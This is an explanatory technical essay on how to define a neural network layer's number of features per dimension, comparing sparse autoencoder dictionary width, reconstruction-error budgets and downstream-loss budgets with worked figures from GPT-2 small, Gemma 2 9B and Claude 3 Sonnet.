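# Defining a Network's Feature Count by Loss Budget or Description Length

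## What features per dimension means, and why dictionary width cannot supply it

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers. Each layer represents the input as a list of numbers called the activation vector, and the length of that list is the layer's number of dimensions, m. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has m = 768 in its residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, try to describe an activation vector in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or the current word belonging to a web address. Researchers commonly assume that each feature has its own direction in the m-dimensional space, and that the activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions of the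 features present.

A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, so a layer that represents more than m features must let some of their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Overlap causes interference, in which a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is present. Interference is rare when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then seldom occur together. If small overlaps are tolerable, the space can hold far more than m features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m.

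The natural measure of superposition is features per dimension, the number of features a layer represents divided by its number of dimensions, m. A value above 1 means superposition. The architecture fixes m, but counting features requires a definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found this hard to define in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and offered three working definitions without committing to any. The first counts any function of the input, which makes mixtures such as "cat plus car" features too. The second counts only properties that people understand, which leaves out whatever a network has discovered that people have not. The third, which they leaned towards, counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to it, though they admitted that this is slightly circular.

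### A toy network with known features

Elhage and colleagues got round the difficulty by making up the features themselves. Each input to their toy model is a vector x in which every entry is one feature. An entry is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses x into m numbers, h = Wx, and the same matrix, transposed, expands them again:

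x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The vector b is a learned offset, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes some of the interference. Training adjusts W and b to bring x′ close to x, counting errors on important features more heavily. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i, so the columns show which features the trained model kept and how it arranged them.

"Toy Models of Superposition" opens with a model that has five features and two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the model kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Features per dimension rose from 1 to 2 to 2.5 while the architecture stayed the same. A version without the ReLU never kept more features than it had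 dimensions, however sparse the data.

For larger models Elhage and colleagues needed a summary number. The squared length ‖Wᵢ‖² is close to 1 if the model represents feature i and close to 0 if it does not. Adding up the squared lengths of all the columns gives the squared Frobenius norm of W, which is therefore roughly the number of features the model has learned, and

features per dimension ≈ ‖W‖² / m.

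"Toy Models of Superposition" plotted the inverse, dimensions per feature, for models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As the data became sparser, the curve plateaued at 1 and then at 1/2, which correspond to one and two features per dimension. The number of available features made little difference as long as it far exceeded the number of dimensions, and doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features learned. In this setting the ratio, as a measure should, responds to the data and the training objective and does not depend on any setting of the measuring instrument.

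The average hides how individual features share the space, so the same authors also defined a feature's dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension that it occupies:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The numerator is the strength with which the model represents feature i. The denominator adds up how far every feature, i included, points along i's direction. With columns of length 1, a feature perpendicular to all the others has D = 1/1 = 1. A feature in an opposed pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, because its partner lies along the same line. In a pentagon the four other directions stand at angles of 72 and 144 degrees and together contribute 1.5, which gives D = 1/2.5 = 2/5.

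Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, called the same quantity capacity and proved that its sum over all features is at most m, the number of dimensions in the layer. This sum doesn't determine the number of features. In a two-dimensional layer, the fractions add up to exactly 2 for two dedicated features, for two opposed pairs (four features) and for one pentagon (five features).

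Turning fractions into a count requires deciding which columns of W count as represented features. This is easy in the toy model, where column lengths cluster near 0 and 1, but the formulas don't include a rule for it. Capacity stays the same when the whole of W shrinks, as Scherlis and colleagues point out, and a column of length 0.01 that is perpendicular to every other column would score a full 1. The Frobenius measure would count that column as one ten-thousandth of a feature, and two columns of squared length 1/2 as a single feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses a test of readability instead of a length threshold. Its packing degree is the number of features per dimension that one decoder of a stated class can read to a stated accuracy.

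### Estimating unknown features with a sparse autoencoder

A language model comes with no list of features and no matrix W that maps features to directions. Researchers can record its activation vectors on a large body of text and must estimate the directions from those. Their standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied to a language model with a single layer. An SAE is itself a small network with two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes n non-negative numbers,

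f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

and the decoder tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum of n learned directions d₁, …, dₙ, each of length 1:

x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + … + fₙdₙ.

The set of directions is the dictionary, one entry of it is a latent, and n is the dictionary width. Training minimises the sum of two terms,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₙ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity that pushes most of the numbers fᵢ to zero on any given input, and λ sets how much error the researcher will accept in return for fewer active latents. Without the penalty, a wide enough autoencoder could copy x perfectly using almost any set of directions, and the dictionary would carry no information about the network. The average number of nonzero latents per input, k, ranges from a few dozen to a few hundred in the dictionaries discussed here.

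Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE, a fairly weak method, partly because more powerful algorithms might recover features from the activations that the network itself cannot read. An SAE has about the same computational power as one of the network's own layers. The set of features therefore already depended on how powerful a method the researcher chose.

Two numbers from a trained SAE could be taken for a feature count. One is the dictionary width n, which the researcher fixed before training. The other is the number of live latents, those that activate at least as often as a chosen threshold on a stated dataset. In wide dictionaries, many latents permanently stop activating early in training, and researchers call these dead. Many papers call latents "features", which makes it easy to forget that a latent is an entry in an estimate and may not match anything the network uses.

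### One layer, many ratios

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. All eight had the same training text and the same sparsity penalty, and only the width differed. Five of them show the pattern, with width divided by m = 768 in the second column:

| Dictionary width n | n / m | Active latents k | Mean squared error |
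|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 4 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 16 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 64 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 128 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

If we treated the dictionary as a list of the network's features, the first row would imply that the layer has one feature per dimension and does not need superposition. For the same layer, the second row would imply 4 features per dimension and the fourth row 64.

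The other columns give no basis for choosing a row. The dictionaries with 3,072 and 49,152 latents both use 42.4 latents per input, so we cannot choose between them by sparsity. The error falls with every doubling of the width, by 0.50 at the first and 0.07 at the last, and never reaches a floor that would indicate a complete dictionary. Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and advise trying several widths to see which suits the task.

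Researchers do not directly set the number of live latents, but in the best-known wide dictionaries that number still rose with width, though more slowly. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) reported three SAEs trained on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with widths of 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432. About 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents were dead, which left roughly 1.03 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live ones. The live count therefore grew about twelvefold while the width grew 32-fold.

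The live count also depends on things unrelated to Claude. Templeton and colleagues expected better training procedures to reduce the number of dead latents, which would raise the count on an unchanged network. They called a latent dead if it did not activate over a sample of 10 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), so a working latent for something that appears once in 50 million tokens would usually be counted as dead.

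Anthropic did not publish the model's size, so outsiders can convert these numbers into features per dimension only by guessing it. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumed a residual stream of 12,000 dimensions, as in the older model GPT-3. It arrived at ratios of 83, 333 and 2,833, but warned that the many dead latents made the real number quite a bit lower. Dividing the 12 million live latents by the same 12,000 dimensions gives about 1,000. The post also guesses that Sonnet is closer in size to a model with 8,200 dimensions, which would give nearly 1,500. All of these ratios depend on an assumed number of dimensions and on the dictionary Anthropic chose to train.

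Templeton and colleagues found that how often a concept occurs in the training text helps predict whether a dictionary has a latent for it. They checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). A concept became more likely than not to have its own latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By that rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents before it was more likely than not to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although the model could list them all. This suggests that the number of live latents mostly reflects how rare a concept can be and still get its own latent.

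A reconstruction can include a concept that has no latent of its own. If a dictionary has one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state, the two together already pick out New York City. A counting rule would have to specify whether a separate latent for the city in a wider dictionary counts as an additional feature.

### Feature splitting

Some of the latents in a wider dictionary are new. The two larger Claude dictionaries, for example, had a group of latents for earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest. Many other latents are narrower versions of ones that a smaller dictionary already had. Bricken and colleagues called this replacement of one latent by several "feature splitting". Their clearest example is base64, a scheme for writing binary data in letters and digits. A dictionary of 512 latents had one that was active on base64 text,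 a dictionary of 4,096 had three, and a dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

The three latents responded to different things. One responded mainly to letters within base64 strings and another mainly to digits. The digit latent made another digit unlikely as the next token, which is correct because the model's tokeniser would have merged two adjacent digits into a single token. The third had no obvious trigger until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encodes readable text. These differences make the wider dictionary's count hard to dismiss as padding. The narrow dictionary's single latent wasn't a mistake either, since all three respond to base64. Both one and three are defensible counts of the layer's base64 features, at different levels of detail.

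Bricken and colleagues left open whether a correct number of features exists. They conjectured that dictionary learning with unlimited width would return an idealised set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise with less specific ones. If so, there is a true number, but getting it exactly right matters less than it might seem, because a dictionary of the wrong width still gives a usable, coarser picture. They also allowed that some features may be continuous, multidimensional families that no finite list of single directions describes uniquely. In that case, they wrote, finding the correct number of features "may not be well-posed", and splitting could continue for as long as the dictionary is widened. Researchers have since tested whether splitting eventually stops.

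Under either view, a count needs a rule that fixes the level of detail, and there are four main proposals. The first sets an error budget, the largest error a dictionary may make, and counts the latents in the smallest dictionary that stays within it. The k-sparse autoencoders in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) make this comparison easier because researchers can set k directly. The second, minimum description length, counts the latents in the dictionary that lets one transmit the activations in the fewest bits. The third weights latents by use, so heavily used latents add more to the total than barely used ones. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) bases this approach on the idea that a larger activation takes up more of the network's limited capacity. The fourth and most restrictive, which includes the packing degree, accepts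 a count only relative to a stated list of features, a stated accuracy and a stated decoder.

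## Counting the latents needed to reach a fixed reconstruction error

Once a researcher decides how much error is acceptable, they can pick the narrowest dictionary that meets that limit from Leask and colleagues' table of five GPT-2 small dictionaries. The narrowest with a mean squared error below 1.5 has 12,288 latents, or 16 per dimension. The narrowest with an error below 1.2 has 98,304, or 128 per dimension. Statisticians have long counted principal components this way, by finding how many are needed to explain, say, 95% of the variance in a dataset.

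A general definition needs an error that means the same thing in every network. The usual choice is the unexplained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction misses. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that always predicts the average activation. Fix the dataset, the average number of active latents k, and a budget ε. Then

n(ε) = the smallest width at which the best dictionary, using k latents per input, leaves at most ε of the variance unexplained,

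and n(ε)/m is the number of features per dimension at that budget.

Because n(ε) is defined by the best dictionary, it doesn't depend on accidents of training. The lowest possible error never rises with width, since a wider dictionary can copy a narrower one and leave the extra latents unused. But trained dictionaries can have higher error as they get wider. *Dictionary learning* (2018) warns that overestimating the size can make an algorithm recover the entries less precisely, so a bigger dictionary need not approximate the data better. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) found an example in the first two layers of Google's language model Gemma 2 9B, where a dictionary of about 131,000 latents had a higher error than one of about 16,000 at k = 50. n(ε) also excludes dead latents, because removing a latent that never activates leaves the error unchanged.

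Researchers have only trained dictionaries to work with, and these can only give an upper bound on n(ε). If a trained dictionary with a million latents meets the budget, n(ε) is at most a million. If it misses, n(ε) could still be a million or less, because a better training run might have met the budget.

The ideas behind this definition are older than sparse autoencoders. *Optimal Non-Linear Models for Sparsity and Sampling* (2007) posed a problem with the same three quantities (dictionary size, sparsity and permitted error) and solved for the smallest error at a given size and sparsity. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, studies the least information needed to represent a signal within what *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) calls a "prescribed distortion budget". *Superposition as Lossy Compression* applies that theory to SAEs, but it minimises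 the latents' total activation rather than their number. Gao and colleagues come closest to n(ε) by comparing how many latents different models need for the same error. None of these works reports n(ε)/m as a layer's feature count, so in this form the proposal is an interpretation of published scaling laws.

### How the error falls with width

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts error from size. Gao and colleagues fitted one to autoencoders trained on GPT-4's activations, at a layer five sixths of the way through the network. Their encoder keeps only the k largest latents on each input. They trained each autoencoder until its error had nearly stopped falling, and found that

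error(n, k) = A(k) · n^(−α(k)) + c(k).

The first term is a power law, so it shrinks by the same fraction each time the width doubles. The second is a floor that does not shrink as the width increases. The reported values are A(k) ≈ 0.61 k^0.26, α(k) ≈ 0.017 + 0.042 ln k, and c(k) ≈ 0.27 k^(−0.085). The law holds only for small k, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions.

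Setting the error equal to ε and solving for n gives the width that a budget requires:

n(ε) = (A / (ε − c))^(1/α), for ε greater than c.

There is no solution if ε ≤ c. The table applies the formula to GPT-4 with a budget of 0.45, which keeps the answers within or near the range of widths Gao and colleagues plotted.

| Active latents k | Exponent α | Floor c | Latents needed for an error of 0.45 |
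|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.199 | 58,000 |
| 64 | 0.192 | 0.188 | 22,000 |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.177 | 11,000 |

Allowing four times as many active latents (k) cuts the required dictionary size to about a fifth. A larger k steepens the power law and lowers the error floor, so the gap between the rows widens as the error budget shrinks. A count for a given budget therefore means little without the value of k, and the budget doesn't help choose k.

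The same study compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, with k held at 32. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, so n(ε) rises with model size. Their error also fell more slowly as latents were added. It is unclear whether n(ε)/m rises too, because larger models usually have more dimensions and Gao and colleagues did not report the ratio.

### A worked example from Gemma 2 9B

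OpenAI has not published GPT-4's number of dimensions, so a full example has to come from an open model. Gemma 2 9B has m = 3,584 in its residual stream. Google DeepMind has released a large collection of SAEs for it, called Gemma Scope, which at layer 20 covers seven widths from about 16,000 to about a million. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the error of these dictionaries on some 247,000 activations, taking at each width the one with k closest to 60. They fitted

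unexplained variance = 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317).

Here c = 0.186, A = 2.708 and 1/α = 3.15. For a budget of 0.25, the distance above the floor is 0.064, and (2.708/0.064)^3.15 comes to about 135,000. The other budgets work the same way:

| Budget ε | Distance above the floor | Latents needed | Latents per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.064 | 135,000 | 38 |
| 0.22 | 0.034 | 1.0 million | 280 |
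| 0.20 | 0.014 | 16 million | 4,600 |
| 0.18 | below the floor | no width suffices | none |

On the fitted curve, unexplained variance falls from 0.311 at the narrowest width to 0.219 at the widest. The row for 0.25 is therefore inside the measured range, and the row for 0.22 is at its edge. The 16 million latents for 0.20 are an extrapolation to about sixteen times the widest dictionary measured, and the last row is an extrapolation to infinite width.

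Within the measured range, the budget gives a count that others can check, which the width alone could not do. For this layer and dataset, with k near 60 and ε = 0.25, the count is about 38 latents per dimension. But it rises steeply as the budget tightens. Lowering ε from 0.25 to 0.24 multiplies the count by 1.7, lowering it from 0.22 to 0.21 triples the count, and lowering it from 0.20 to 0.19 multiplies the count by about 50, to some 850 million latents. The count rises this fast because it depends on the budget's distance above the floor raised to the power −3.15, so halving that distance multiplies the count by about nine.

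Small errors in the fitted floor have the same effect. If the true floor were 0.190 and the other two constants stayed the same, the budget of 0.20 would require 47 million latents instead of 16 million. A fit of three constants to seven dictionaries, whose k is only approximately equal, is too imprecise to rule out a difference of 0.004. Zaher and colleagues examined all 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries for the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but could fit a floor at only six of the 68 layers, because the other layers have dictionaries of just two widths. Layer 20 had the highest fitted floor of the three 9B layers where a fit was possible, so it is not typical.

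### What the remaining error consists of

If the floor were a property of the layer, its value would tell us something about the network. To find out what the error contains, Engels and colleagues fitted, for each dictionary, the linear map that best predicts the error vector, x − x̂, from the activation x, and added the prediction to the reconstruction. At layer 20, with k near 60, the unexplained variance was then about 0.122 at every dictionary width. They call this remaining part the nonlinear error. The linearly predictable part shrank as the dictionaries widened, so it is the part likely to contain features that a wider dictionary would learn.

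At the widest dictionary, the fitted total error of 0.219 consists of 0.122 nonlinear error, 0.064 linear error that would remain however far the trend continued, and 0.033 from features the dictionary has not learned yet. At the narrowest dictionary, unlearned features account for 0.125 and the other two parts are the same. Only the error from unlearned features shrinks as the dictionary widens, and by a million latents it makes up about 15% of the total.

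Engels and colleagues suggest that the constant linear remainder may be dense structure, which is activation content spread over too many directions for a small set of latents to express. They suggest that the constant nonlinear part may be error the autoencoder introduces by reconstructing features it has already learned with the wrong direction or strength. To test the split, they used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, so that they knew the true features, and added noise either to the activations (imitating dense structure) or to the output (imitating introduced error). Their estimates of the two parts had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise added. However, the method failed on sums of random vectors even without noise, so it relies on the feature directions having some of the structure of real latents.

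A second test gave weaker support. If the nonlinear error contains few unlearned features, a new SAE should reconstruct it less well than the linear error. Engels and colleagues trained one SAE on the linear part of a 16,000-latent dictionary's error and another on the nonlinear part. The first left 54% of the variance unexplained and the second left 59%, a modest difference in the predicted direction.

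The most telling experiment for the feature count changed the encoder and left the dictionaries alone. An ordinary SAE computes all its latents in one step. Engels and colleagues replaced that step with gradient pursuit, a search that picks latents one after another to match whatever is still unexplained, and kept the number of active latents the same on each input. The new fit was

unexplained variance = 0.136 + 2.342 n^(−0.272).

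The two curves are never more than about 0.03 apart over the measured widths, but the counts they give differ much more. Meeting a budget of 0.25 now takes 67,000 latents (19 per dimension) instead of 135,000. A budget of 0.20 takes 560,000 (about 160 per dimension) instead of 16 million, which is now within the measured range. A budget of 0.18, which no width could meet before, takes 2.2 million. The network, the layer and the learned directions are all unchanged, so at least 0.05 of the original floor came from the encoder. Anyone reporting a budgeted count therefore has to specify the encoder as well as k. The stronger encoder isn't necessarily the right one, given Bricken and colleagues' concern about recovering features that the network itself cannot access.

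### Why a fitted floor is not a proven limit

Under the literal definition of n(ε), the reconstruction error has no floor. Gao and colleagues had not expected one, because an arbitrarily large autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly. Even k = 1 is enough if there are so many latents that one points almost exactly along any given activation. They added the constant because it substantially improved their fits, and suggested that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, with pure noise as the extreme case.

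In such an extreme case, the error would fall slowly as the dictionary grows. *Sparse Linear Representation* (Jeong and Kim, 2009) considers vectors with no structure in a space of m dimensions and proves that, when dictionary size n grows exponentially with m, the best dictionary has an error of about n^(−2k/m). For Gemma's 3,584 dimensions and k = 60, that formula gives roughly 10²² latents for an error of 0.18. So n(0.18) exists, but a dictionary of that size would just tile the space with directions, and we would learn nothing about the network's features from its width. Gao and colleagues make the same point about their k = 1 example, which they call "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

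Under the same formula, an error can fall so slowly that it looks constant. With these values the exponent 2k/m is only 0.033, so a 64-fold increase in width, the whole range of the Gemma dictionaries, would reduce the unstructured part by about 13%. It would fall even less if most of the 60 active latents were used for structured features. With seven data points, such a slow decline is very hard to distinguish from a true floor. Zaher and colleagues compared the formula with a floor to one that replaces the floor with a second power law. On a standard score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, the formula with a floor did better than this and two other alternatives at five of the six layers. This is a good reason to use the simpler formula within the measured range, but it doesn't show that the second exponent is exactly zero, as the claim about 0.18 would require.

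Training length probably matters too. Google DeepMind trained the narrowest Gemma dictionaries on 4 billion tokens and those with a million latents on 16 billion. Zaher and colleagues estimate that the widest needed about 60 billion, roughly four times what they got, based on the rate at which Gao and colleagues found training needs to grow. Undertraining raises the error of the widest dictionaries, which makes the curve look flatter and raises the fitted floor. Other possible causes lie in the layer itself. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) mentions an extraordinary number of very rare features as one reason SAEs may miss structure, and Zaher and colleagues argue that curved structures leave an error that a few straight directions cannot remove.

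### Whether any budget is natural

All of this would matter less if some property of the network determined a single value of ε. A round number from statistics, such as 5% of the variance, won't work because it is far below both floors fitted for layer 20.

Stopping where the curve bends is a more promising idea, but the supposedly natural count it gives depends on the encoder even more than the count at a budget of 0.25 did. For a power law plus a constant, the obvious candidate for the bend is the width (A/c)^(1/α), where the power-law term has shrunk to the size of the floor. For the original Gemma fit, this is about 4,700 latents, or 1.3 per dimension, at an unexplained variance of 0.37. That width is well below the narrowest dictionary that Engels and colleagues measured. With the stronger encoder, the bend moves to 35,000 latents, or 10 per dimension, which is more than seven times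 as many.

Stopping when another doubling of the width no longer helps much would require a threshold as arbitrary as ε. In the original fit, the reduction in unexplained variance declines smoothly from 0.025 at the first doubling to 0.008 at the last. A layer might still have a characteristic width at which the trend in its error changes, which would be a much better reason to stop. One of the alternatives that Zaher and colleagues tested included such a transition, but it was among those that did worse than the plain floor at five of six layers.

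In signal processing, the natural budget is usually the noise level, because reconstructing a measurement more precisely than the instrument recorded it is pointless. *Dictionary Learning with Almost Sure Error Constraints* (2019) notes that exact reconstruction is ideal when there is no noise, and that allowing some error can give a sparser code. Activations are nearly noiseless, because the same text and weights give the same vector apart from tiny rounding errors. A budget set at the level of those errors would be near zero, where the ideal count is extremely large and the fitted formula has no solution.

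"Noise" could also mean the part of the activation the network doesn't use. The floor is a poor candidate for this, because a budget exactly equal to it gives an infinite count and there is evidence that the network uses the variance below it. Engels and colleagues ran Gemma with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation, then added back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error. Each part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. If some of the variance is safe to ignore, finding it requires measuring the network's predictions, which reconstruction error doesn't take into account.

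## Counting the latents needed to keep the model's own loss within a budget

Reconstruction error weights all variance equally, but a network's output may hardly depend on the direction in which its activations vary most. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found such a direction at layer 10 of GPT-2 small. They replaced the activation's component along that direction with the component from an unrelated text, at every position except the first. This barely changed the model's predictions, and changed them less than the same replacement along any of the next 29 directions in order of variance.

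A dictionary trained to reconstruct activations still has to represent this direction. When Braun and colleagues mapped latents by similarity, one cluster contained 593 latents from such a dictionary. They had no common meaning, but all pointed away from the high-variance direction. A dictionary trained mainly to preserve the model's predictions had only two latents in the same cluster. The 593 are only about 2% of the first dictionary's live latents, but a count based on variance includes them all.

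The obvious remedy is to set the budget in terms of downstream loss, which is the network's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces its activations. The feature count is then the smallest number of latents that keeps the rise in this loss below ε, again with k latents active per input.

### Running the network on the reconstruction

To measure downstream loss, researchers first run the model normally on some text and record p, the probabilities it gives to every possible next token at each position. They then run it again on the same text, replace the activation x at the chosen layer with the reconstruction x̂, and let the remaining layers compute new probabilities q from it. There are two common ways to compare q with p:

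rise in cross-entropy = average of [log p(actual next token) − log q(actual next token)]

KL divergence = average of Σₜ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)]

The first uses only the token that actually came next, so a prediction that improves by luck can cancel one that gets worse. The second sums the changes over all tokens t in the vocabulary and is zero only if no prediction has changed.

For a small error e = x − x̂, the KL divergence is approximately ½ eᵀFe, where the matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions are to a change in each direction. The squared reconstruction error, eᵀe, would be proportional to this only if the predictions were equally sensitive in all directions.

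In practice, reconstruction error and downstream loss often move together. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between reconstruction error and both measures of downstream loss when they held k fixed and varied only the dictionary's size. Within one training method, a loss budget is therefore much like a reconstruction budget in different units. If the reconstruction error has a floor, so does the loss, and the number of latents needed still climbs steeply as the budget approaches that floor. Across training methods, the same reconstruction error can come with different losses. At k = 128 on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues' autoencoders had a lower downstream loss than three other types with the same reconstruction error.

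### Choosing a scale for the loss

A rise of 0.1 in cross-entropy is hard to judge by itself, so many papers report the "loss recovered":

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_reconstructed) / (L_ablated − L_original)

L_ablated is the loss after the researcher sets the activation to zero (zero ablation) or replaces it with its average over many inputs (mean ablation). Suppose a model has a loss of 3.1, which rises to 3.3 with the dictionary's reconstruction, 7.1 under mean ablation and 11.1 under zero ablation. The dictionary then recovers 95% of the loss measured against mean ablation and 97.5% measured against zero ablation, so it would meet a 97% budget only with zero ablation as the baseline. Shi and colleagues note that published studies use both baselines and that scores from the two methods are not comparable.

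Zero ablation is an especially lenient baseline, because removing the whole residual stream raises the loss enormously. Against that baseline, Gao and colleagues' dictionary of 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss. They preferred to measure how much pretraining compute a model would need to reach the loss that GPT-4 had with the reconstruction in place, and found that it was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. The two figures differ so much because loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large reduction in compute.

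Converting loss to equivalent pretraining compute gives a budget a practical meaning. For example, one could require a dictionary to preserve at least half of the model's effective pretraining compute. But the conversion depends on how loss scales with compute for that family of models, which outsiders often don't know. The threshold is also still arbitrary, since half is no better justified than a tenth.

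A well-known count from 2018 had to settle on a threshold too. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, wanted to know how many adjustable numbers a network needs to learn a task. They froze a network's D randomly chosen starting weights θ₀ and let training adjust only a shorter list of d numbers, z:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

P is a fixed random matrix that spreads the d numbers over all D weights. Li and colleagues increased d until the network reached 90% of baseline performance, and called that value of d the intrinsic dimension. A network with 199,210 weights had an intrinsic dimension of about 750 for classifying handwritten digits. Across 20 networks for the same task, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33.

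"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" first required the full baseline performance, but the resulting count varied widely because, near the maximum, a tiny change in accuracy greatly changes where the curve crosses the threshold. After looking at the curves, the paper settled on 90% as a compromise between good performance and a stable measurement. The same approach could help with dictionaries by keeping the budget away from the steep part of the curve. However, the count of 750 measures how many independent requirements the task places on the weights. The 750 numbers themselves are not features, since any other random matrix P would work as well.

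### Dictionaries trained on the model's predictions

If downstream loss is the right budget, it makes sense to train dictionaries on it directly. Braun and colleagues compared three types of SAE, all trained with the usual sparsity penalty and with the language model's weights frozen. The ordinary type minimises reconstruction error. The end-to-end type minimises the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions from the reconstruction. The third type adds to this KL divergence the squared error in the activations of all later layers, to discourage reconstructions that the model processes differently from the original.

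All the dictionaries started with 46,080 latents, 60 for each of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. Braun and colleagues called a latent live if it activated at all on 500,000 tokens. At layer 6 they picked one dictionary of each type with a similar rise in loss, over the model's normal loss of 3.139:

| Dictionary | Active latents k | Live latents | Live latents per dimension | Rise in cross-entropy |
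|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 34 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 29 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end plus later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 20 | 0.125 |

The third dictionary had 42% fewer live latents than the ordinary one and a slightly lower loss. In similar comparisons, the reduction was 56% at layer 2 and 24% at layer 10.

The dictionaries in the table differ in k, however, with the ordinary one using about twice as many latents per input as the others. With k near 40, an ordinary dictionary with 21,000 live latents raised the loss by 0.228, while an end-to-end dictionary with 25,000 raised it by 0.099. At that sparsity, the end-to-end dictionary had more live latents but could meet a loss budget that the ordinary one missed. Starting with 100 latents per dimension instead of 60 barely improved the ordinary dictionaries' trade-off between k and loss, so extra width probably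 wouldn't have closed the gap.

The live counts also depend on training settings. Braun and colleagues could reduce the number of live latents in all three types by raising the learning rate, which up to a point increased the loss only slightly. Starting with a wider dictionary increased the number of live latents. The 15,000 is therefore an upper bound on the number of latents needed to meet the budget, just as trained dictionaries gave only upper bounds under a reconstruction budget.

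A stable count doesn't guarantee a stable list of features. When Braun and colleagues repeated the training with a different random seed, the overall results barely changed, but the purely end-to-end dictionary learned quite different directions. Many different sets of directions can evidently produce nearly the same predictions. The ordinary dictionaries and those also trained on later layers learned similar directions each time.

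### How well the saving holds up

Braun and colleagues concluded that ordinary dictionaries use latents to represent patterns in the data that matter little to the network. Some later evidence supports this. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reported that most latents in ordinary dictionaries had no causal effect on the computation of models trained on artificial languages.

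But much of the end-to-end advantage may come from a small correction that can be learned late in training. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained dictionaries on reconstruction error and switched to a mixture of reconstruction error and KL divergence for only the last 25 million tokens. This final stage cut the rise in cross-entropy by 20 to 50%. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 latents, the result matched or beat full end-to-end training at k = 40, 80 and 160, though not at k = 20. A correction of rank 2, close to the lowest possible rank, could achieve over half of the improvement.

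Karvonen inferred that ordinary dictionaries share an error that is easy to correct. If so, an ordinary dictionary may miss a loss budget even though it has enough useful latents, and widening it would be a wasteful fix. Anyone who reports a count at a loss budget should therefore say whether the dictionary had such a final stage.

Karvonen also found that dictionaries trained end to end for the whole of training scored lower than ordinary ones on several tests of latent quality, despite a similar loss. One of these tests checks whether a researcher can edit a single attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, without changing its other attributes. Some of this evidence is weak, since Shi and colleagues cite an audit that advises against using two of the other tests. Karvonen acknowledges that end-to-end dictionaries may be more faithful to the network's computation in ways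 these tests don't measure.

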